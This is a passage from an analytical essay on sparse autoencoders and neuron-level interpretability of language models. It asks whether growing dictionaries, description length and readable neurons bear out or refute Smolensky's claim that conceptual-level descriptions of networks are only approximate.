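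Dimension and curvature are correlated in the real models, so the researchers separated their effects by building 150 artificial surfaces in a 128-dimensional space, with 4 to 16 intrinsic dimensions and varying amounts of bending. They trained TopK SAEs on these surfaces with 32 active latents and up to 4,096 atoms. How fast the error fell as the dictionary grew depended mainly on dimension, which on its own accounted for 82 percent of the variation, compared with 9 percent for curvature. The error left at the largest dictionary size depended more on curvature, which accounted for 51 percent of the variation, compared with 23 percent for dimension. These shares exclude surfaces with six or fewer dimensions, where 32 active latents can cover both the surface and its bending.

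Thirteen of the surfaces were completely flat, and their error fell below 0.002 percent. This is another case of the first trivial dictionary, because 32 active latents can directly describe the surfaces' 16 or fewer dimensions.

The evidence about true floors is weaker. Only three layers in each model had SAEs of enough widths to fit a floor. In both models, the layers with higher dimension and curvature had higher fitted floors. Three layers can be ordered in six ways, so if geometry were unrelated to the floors, both models would match by chance one time in 36.

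The fits also depend heavily on the assumed curve. In the three layers of the 2B model, the exponent was between 0.38 and 0.40 with a floor, but between 0.12 and 0.23 without one. Zaher and colleagues compared the law with a floor to several alternatives, including a sum of two power laws like the invented curve above. The law with a floor did best in five of the six layers on a standard score that rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters. A sum of two power laws has an additional parameter, so it would tend to score worse than the law with a floor whenever the two fit about equally well.

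Incomplete training could have raised the fitted floors. The Gemma Scope SAEs with a million latents trained on 16 billion tokens. By the rule that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, they would have needed about 60 billion to train as fully as the narrowest ones. An undertrained wide SAE has more error than it would if fully trained, which makes the curve flatten too early. Zaher and colleagues excluded measurements where the error rose with width or fell at an implausible rate, and most of the excluded measurements came from the two largest widths.

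They also argue that curvature would leave an error even with unlimited atoms, if the number of active latents is small compared with the number of ways the surface can bend. They reason that a sum of k atoms stays within a flat space, while the surface curves away from it. But the size of this gap depends on the distance between the point and the atoms, and an SAE with unlimited atoms can have some arbitrarily close to every point. For the circle, the error with one active latent is (π/n)²/3, which goes to zero as the number of atoms n grows. Their conclusion makes a more limited claim, that the remaining error grows with curvature and falls only slowly over the widths that anyone can train.

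### A component that varies in every direction

Curved features still have few dimensions, whereas the hardest case for an SAE is a component that varies equally in all directions, as random noise does. A counting argument shows that a larger dictionary would help little with such a component.

Suppose the component has d dimensions, and the SAE may use k of its n atoms on each input. The sums of any particular k atoms fill a flat slice of the space with k dimensions. The number of slices is the number of ways to choose k atoms from n:

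C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!)

A given slice captures on average only k/d of a random vector's squared length, or 1.7 percent for d = 3,584 and k = 60. The SAE does better than this because it can pick the slice that best suits each vector. The chance that a given slice leaves a share of at most δ unexplained is no more than about

(δ/c)^((d−k)/2), where c = ((d − k)/d) · (k/d)^(k/(d−k))

For these values of d and k, c is about 0.92. A typical vector has a slice this good only if the chance multiplied by the number of slices is at least 1. Solving for δ gives a lower limit on the unexplained share:

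δ ≥ c · C(n, k)^(−2/(d−k))

*Sparse Linear Representation* (2009) proves a bound of this form for large d. The table gives the limit for 60 active latents and the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B.

| Width | Ways to choose 60 atoms | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | About 10^171 | 73% |
| 16.8 million | About 10^352 | 58% |
| 1 trillion | About 10^638 | 40% |

Reducing the error to 10 percent would take a dictionary of about 4 × 10²⁹ atoms. Adding active latents helps far more than widening the dictionary. With 120 active latents instead of 60, a dictionary of 16,384 atoms has a limit of 57 percent, about the same as a dictionary a thousand times as wide with 60 active latents. Trained SAEs do worse than the limit. For the noise that Gao and colleagues used, with 768 dimensions and 32 active latents, the limit falls roughly as n^(−0.09), while the measured error fell as n^(−0.04).

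Real activations cannot consist mostly of such a component. At a similar L0, a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 atoms leaves about 31 percent of the variance unexplained in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, far below 73 percent. But noise could make up a smaller share. If it made up 20 percent of the variance and concepts made up the rest, the SAE would use nearly all its active latents for the concepts, because each latent explains much more variance there. The error would then seem to level off near 20 percent. This is close to the floor fitted for GPT-4, though the similarity does not establish that GPT-4's activations contain noise.

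If the component is noise that later layers do not use, it does not support the thesis. If they do use it, the counting argument shows only that no short sum of atoms can describe it, and another kind of description might still work. For instance, a formula with many terms could generate a component that an SAE reconstructs no better than random noise, just as a short program can generate numbers that look random.

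### Changing the vocabulary and changing the network

Smolensky's limits concern the network, whereas a larger dictionary changes only the vocabulary used to describe it. His comparison with Newtonian mechanics illustrates the difference. At half the speed of light, ½mv² gives a kinetic energy about 19 percent too low. Slowing the body down would reduce the error by bringing the physical system closer to the Newtonian limit. Adding the next term from relativity, ⅜mv⁴/c², where c is now the speed of light, reduces the error to about 4 percent without changing the body's speed, and more terms would make it as small as anyone wanted. But these terms come from relativity, so the better result doesn't show that Newton's theory was exact. Similarly, new atoms can reduce an SAE's error without showing that the old concepts were exact, and the new atoms may not be concepts themselves.

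The scaling laws for dictionary width therefore test revisionism more directly than limitivism, because testing limitivism requires comparing different networks. Gao and colleagues compared models of increasing size from the GPT-4 family, using autoencoders with 32 active latents. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew.

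This may not contradict Smolensky's prediction that a network with more units should be easier to describe in symbols, because larger language models also learn more. If a model has twice as many units but represents three times as many features, its features may overlap more. A fair test would hold the number of features constant by training networks of different sizes on one task with a fixed set of concepts. Random directions in m dimensions have a typical overlap of about 1/√m, so four times as many units would roughly halve the interference. Limitivists should expect a dictionary of the task's concepts to become more accurate in the larger networks, even with no added atoms.

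How much a vanishing error would count against limitivism depends on the size of the dictionary needed. If the error nearly disappeared with ten million recognisable atoms, 50 of them active at a time, the revisionist would be right about states. Smolensky's claim about processing could still be true, because an exact vocabulary for states need not have simple laws. If the error disappeared only at a trillion atoms, that would count little against limitivism. At one label per second, a person would need 194 days to read the labels for 16.8 million atoms and about 32,000 years for a trillion, so the trillion-atom dictionary would not be the tractable description that hypothesis 8c rules out.

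A persistent error floor would not by itself refute revisionism, because revisionists could reply that single directions are the wrong vocabulary and that a better one would include circles, surfaces and quantities that are always present. That reply would be convincing if such a vocabulary lowered the floor at the same level of complexity. Revisionism would be much harder to defend if several vocabularies left about the same error and that error affected the model's predictions.

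It would matter to limitivists whether the lower level could explain the floor. Zaher and colleagues take a step toward such an explanation by using measurements of a layer's own activations to predict how much the layer gains from a wider dictionary. But their prediction comes from a statistical fit across layers. A full explanation would use the network's weights to derive both the shape of the activations and the error that a dictionary of a given size must leave.

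## Whether a closer fit is still a description in concepts

Smolensky denied that a network has a precise description at the conceptual level, so a dictionary with a small reconstruction error counts against him only if its atoms stand for concepts. The error cannot show whether they do, because an SAE calculates its latents from the activation itself, while someone describing the network in concepts has only the text and the labels.

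Let dᵢ be the atom for latent i, and let ẑᵢ be the value that a reader would predict for that latent from its label. A description that uses the predicted values misses

x − (b + Σ ẑᵢdᵢ) = error(x) + Σ (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)dᵢ

The sum on the right is the error that the labels add. For example, if x = (4, 3, 1) and the SAE has no bias and two atoms along the first two axes, it gives latents of 4 and 3 and misses (0, 0, 1). If the labels lead the reader to predict 3 and 3, they add an error of (1, 0, 0), and the squared error rises from 1 to 2. If a researcher then adds an atom along the third axis, but nobody can tell what it stands for, the reader predicts 0 for it. Reconstruction error falls to zero, but the squared error of the reader's prediction is still 2, so the description in concepts is no better.

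### Which level the features occupy

Smolensky called the activities of single units subsymbols, because many of them together do the work of one symbol. SAE latents are harder to classify as symbols or subsymbols. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on pictures of it, and reaches its highest values only for that bridge. After Anthropic's researchers amplified this latent, the model named the bridge when asked about the most calorific food at McDonald's. Another latent is active for trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

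Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that such features serve some of the functions of human concepts, because the features let a model connect different descriptions of the same thing. But they do not expect every feature to match a human concept, since training keeps any distinction that improves prediction. Some features concern the model's own task, such as refusing to answer or recognising a request for a summary.

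A feature is at the conceptual level if people use the concept in doing the task, whether or not it has a short English label. "Roundedness preceded by frontalness", from the network that learned past tenses, is an English phrase, but Smolensky counted it as subconceptual because speakers do not think about it when they say "went". Conversely, a pattern that takes a paragraph to describe is conceptual if a radiologist consciously looks for it. For predicting text, it is often unclear which concepts people use.

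Smolensky also explained that people put knowledge into words so that many people can use it and check whether they reach the same conclusions. This suggests testing a label by giving it to several people and seeing whether they agree on which texts should activate the latent.

Another way to define the conceptual level is by the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, identified such representations and found that the model could report them, change them on request and use them in flexible reasoning. They describe a much larger volume of automatic processing underneath. This resembles Smolensky's division between conscious rule following and intuition, though the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. In the comparison that Shi and colleagues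 report, most SAE atoms lay outside the directions of these verbalizable representations. If the conceptual level is what a model can verbalise, a dictionary could reconstruct activations very well and still be mostly subconceptual.

### Fixed directions and changing contexts

An SAE atom always points in the same direction, whereas Smolensky's pattern for coffee depended on the container the coffee was in. Adding atoms for different containers could lower the error, but it would not give the network a single fixed pattern for coffee.

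A direction's effect on the network may also depend on its strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The vector produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors that each steered well for one task but, when added together, steered for an unrelated one.

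These results conflict with two assumptions behind most readings of SAEs: that a larger latent means more of the same concept, and that adding atoms combines their meanings. They do not show how often either assumption fails on ordinary text. Hewitt optimised the vectors to have these effects, so the vectors may be unlike anything the model normally produces. A dictionary trained on normal activations could have labels that are reliable for those activations but misleading for ones a researcher has edited.

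### Splitting and absorption

As dictionaries grow, atoms often become more specific. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several widths on the same one-layer model. With 512 atoms, one latent was active on base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 atoms, three latents were active on base64, one mostly on letters, one on digits, and one on base64 that encoded readable text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

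Splitting can reveal a distinction that the model uses, but it can also replace a general vocabulary with a list of cases. Suppose a model represents ten colours and ten shapes separately. Twenty atoms can describe every coloured shape with two active latents. With a hundred atoms, one for each combination, each coloured shape needs only one active latent. A large enough SAE may learn the longer list because its training penalises active latents but not extra atoms. If the training text never mentioned purple hexagons, that list may have no atom for them, whereas the twenty separate atoms still describe them.

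A related problem, absorption, makes labels wrong without adding any reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues (2024) found it by studying latents for the first letters of words. A latent that seemed to mean "begins with S" was inactive on some words that begin with S, such as "short", which had a latent of its own.

Training favours this because it reduces the number of active latents. Suppose the perpendicular unit vectors s and w are the directions for words beginning with S and for the word "short", and the activation for "short" is s + w. A dictionary with atoms s and w needs two latents to reconstruct this activation exactly, while a dictionary with atoms s and (s + w)/√2 needs only one. In the second dictionary, the "short" latent has absorbed the information about the first letter, so the "begins with S" latent stays off. Anyone who relies on the "begins with S" label will wrongly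 conclude that the model does not represent the first letter.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their smaller inner dictionaries have to reconstruct activations on their own. An inner dictionary that contains s but has no atom for "short" must use s for that word too. Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that this design cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by about two percentage points. The dictionary with the larger error therefore had more reliable labels, so choosing between the two by FVU alone would favour the less conceptual description.

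### Whether the features are the network's own

If a network had one correct conceptual vocabulary, better dictionaries should converge on it. Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning a complete set whose members do not break down further.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether an SAE's dictionary is complete by moving latents into it from a larger SAE trained on the same activations. Some could replace existing latents, but others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. The paper also tests whether latents break down further by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE rewrote the direction for Einstein as a sum of directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Einstein is still a concept, since people use both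 the whole and the parts, but the units in a larger dictionary need not be more basic.

The latents an SAE learns also depend on the random starting values used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only those values. Only about 30 percent of the latents had a counterpart in the other SAE. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations rather than the definitive list of what the model uses.

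A limitivist can accept several approximate vocabularies for one network, but revisionists expect research to produce an exact conceptual theory, and two dictionaries that disagree about most of their latents cannot both be that theory's vocabulary. Revisionists could reply that the dictionaries are incomplete samples from a larger true one. If so, the unmatched latents from each seed should keep their meanings in a combined dictionary and reduce its reconstruction error.

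Even a stable set of readable features might not come from anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict social emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. SAEs can likewise give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random.

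One likely reason is that text already has the structure SAEs extract. A random network gives the token "dog" a different vector from the token "Paris", and its layers may largely preserve that difference. An SAE can then learn a latent for "dog", with an accurate label, from a network that has learned nothing about dogs. The same result is less likely for facts that a network has to calculate. In chess, for instance, SAEs trained on a random transformer recovered almost none of the board.

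A good label therefore supports a weaker claim than people may assume. Shi and colleagues distinguish between finding a feature in an activation and explaining what the network does with it, which requires changing the feature and measuring the effect. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing an explanation against specific alternatives, as a statistician would. For SAE features, an obvious alternative is a random network. If a feature scores equally well in a random network, it is poor evidence that the trained network uses the concept.

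### The length of a description

Enlarging a dictionary can always reduce its error, so a fair comparison has to penalize both size and error. One way is to measure description length, the number of bits needed to write down an activation using the dictionary and to correct the remaining error. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) proposed choosing SAEs by this kind of measure.

With n atoms and k active latents, saying which atoms are active takes log₂ C(n, k) bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. Writing down their strengths takes a further fixed amount for each latent. If the error spreads evenly over d directions, as random noise does, reducing it from a share v of the variance to a share t takes

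(d/2) log₂(v/t) bits

The last cost is the dictionary itself, which a researcher writes down once and can spread over every token it describes.

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to GPT-4 that gives the reconstruction error for each dictionary width at 50 active latents. GPT-4's dimensions are not public, so suppose that its activations have 3,000 numbers. Suppose also that each number in an atom takes 16 bits and that the dictionary describes 40 billion tokens. The table shows how many bits per token are needed to reduce the error to 1 percent of the variance. It leaves out the bits for the strengths, which are the same at every width.

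| Width | Error before correction | Choosing atoms | Correcting the error | Storing the dictionary | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 48.0% | 486 | 8,377 | Less than 1 | About 8,860 |
| 16.8 million | 27.4% | 986 | 7,164 | 20 | About 8,170 |
| 1 trillion | 20.3% | 1,779 | 6,515 | 1.2 million | About 1.2 million |

The dictionary of 16.8 million atoms gives the shortest description of the three, although it misses 27.4 percent of the variance. Increasing the dictionary to a trillion atoms saves 649 bits of correction but adds 793 bits for choosing among the atoms, so the description becomes 144 bits longer even without counting storage. If the error were concentrated in fewer directions, corrections would take fewer bits and there would be less reason to enlarge the dictionary.

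This calculation makes "usable size" more precise. Revisionists should expect some conceptual vocabulary to give a short description with almost no error, while limitivists should expect the shortest conceptual description to leave an error that later layers use. The figures fit the limitivist's expectation for dictionaries of single directions, but another vocabulary might do better. For example, a circle and an angle describe the days of the week more briefly than a separate atom for each day.

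A short description is not necessarily a conceptual one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect understanding with compression but point out that a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. In the table, an atom also adds the same amount to the description length whether or not anyone can label it. To compare conceptual descriptions, researchers would have to measure error using the values that readers predict from the labels. A meaningless atom would then lengthen the description without reducing the error.

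### Readable neurons and the conceptual unit hypothesis

In his article, Smolensky states and rejects the conceptual unit hypothesis (his hypothesis 9), which holds that single units in the intuitive processor have essentially the same meanings as the words of a natural language. The idea that a network's concepts need not line up with its neurons is still closely associated with him. Arora and colleagues cite his earlier work for this idea in the first sentence of their abstract, but then present evidence that neurons are a good basis.

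If hypothesis 9 were true of transformers, it would count against the approximation thesis more directly than a better SAE could, because the neurons' activations leave no reconstruction error. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

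Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons acquiring related meanings as they learn. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The percentages depend on how much weak activations are weighted and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata treats them as a rough guide.

Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by measuring how well other models could use them. Given a description, a model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Models could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. In a third test, the researchers removed a neuron and then put in values that a model had predicted from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this repaired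 73 percent of the damage that the test could repair.

The remaining 27 percent is the neurons' counterpart to dark matter. For neurons, the reconstruction error in the formula at the beginning of the section is zero, but the error from the labels is not. If a layer's output were a sum of many unrelated contributions of equal variance, and descriptions missed 27 percent of the variance of each, they would miss 27 percent of the variance of the whole output, about as much as many SAEs do. The published figure measures damage to the model rather than variance, and covers only strong activations, so the true share of variance missed could be quite different.

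Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. In a follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they chose neurons by their apparent meanings and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

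There are several reasons to doubt that these findings revive hypothesis 9. A neuron can have one job without standing for one concept. The neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel writer has a job that concerns a word rather than either person. Facts also remain distributed. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Smolensky could accept a network whose single units have readable, fine-grained meanings and whose larger items are patterns across those units. His own circuit network had readable units and followed Ohm's law only approximately.

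The description is also very long. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 percent, according to inneratom-ai. That is an average of about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, compared with 10 to 150 active latents in its SAEs. A person reading one label per second would need more than three days for a single token. Using neurons avoids reconstruction error but loses the tractability that hypothesis 8c is about.

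Some of the apparent clarity may come from the choice of model. In a mixture-of-experts model, such as the one Tigges and colleagues studied, a router sends each token to a few of many small blocks of neurons. A neuron that receives only tokens from recipes will look like a cooking neuron even if it responds to them indiscriminately. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used, nor have they tested Cammarata's figure of 90 percent.

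Descriptions might also fail on text unlike the examples that produced them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing them on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Smolensky expected conceptual descriptions to fail under unusual conditions, so this would be a useful test of his view. If a neuron's label predicted its activity as well on such inputs as on ordinary text, that would be better evidence for hypothesis 9 than high accuracy on ordinary text alone.

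Even if the neurons were readable, the rest of the transformer would still need explaining. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition among neurons but a good deal in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression. Neurons communicate through the residual stream, so superposition there would affect any attempt to state rules that connect them.

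Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain the difficulty in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, although unlike Cammarata they regard neurons as mixing several features. Even with a perfect set of features, the narrow residual stream would create connections between unrelated ones. Reading the weights as rules would then produce rules such as "if the text is about chess, make French verbs more likely", which might never matter because the two features never occur together. An analyst would have to identify and remove these accidental connections to get usable laws, so a complete set of readable units is not yet a complete set of conceptual laws.

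### Concepts, holism and tacit knowledge

SAE features have also come up in an older philosophical debate about whether meanings have parts. Language models learn words from the words that appear around them, which suggests holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to all the others. An SAE suggests the opposite view, that the vector for "Einstein" breaks down into a short list of meaningful components.

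A holist can accept the list of features and still deny that each one has its meaning independently. On this reading, features give every word a position, like the axes of a map, but the meaning still comes from how the positions relate. This reply works best if there is a definite number of features. It is doubtful that current SAEs have found such a number, because features split as the dictionary grows and differ between training seeds. This is also a problem for anyone who takes features to be the basic parts of meaning.

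Neither picture is enough to establish whether the approximation thesis is true. If features have sharp, independent meanings, they could serve as the symbols that an exact conceptual theory needs. If their meanings depend on the whole system, short labels will probably leave something out, as Smolensky expected. But a holist could also hold that the whole system of relations has an exact but very long description.

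There is now good evidence that many familiar concepts have their own directions, but it is a much stronger claim that everything a network computes consists of features with simple meanings. A computer program may keep a counter of how many times it has repeated a step. The counter has an exact role in the program but stands for nothing in the input or output, so someone who studied only the inputs that change it would struggle to label it. A network could have variables of this kind, and an SAE might reconstruct them perfectly.

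Some knowledge may not correspond to any variable at all. Daniel Dennett heard the designer of one chess program criticise a rival program for thinking it should get its queen out early. This usefully and accurately summarised how the rival played, but no line of its code represented that aim, which came from the interaction of many other rules. An SAE is designed to find what a network represents explicitly, so it would find no atom for getting the queen out early, and its absence would cause no reconstruction error.

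Dennett's example also complicates the idea that descriptions in concepts fail only when they leave part of the system unaccounted for. "It gets its queen out early" is a description in concepts, and it predicts the program's play fairly well, as Smolensky thought symbolic descriptions often do. But its accuracy depends on how the program behaves across many games, and no inventory of the program's internal states would reveal that accuracy.

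Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the opposing hope as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that neural networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. Smolensky could accept this conjecture, because people can understand an equation over subconceptual units without using the concepts of the task. The algorithms would contradict his thesis only if people could understand them in those concepts, precisely and at a manageable length.
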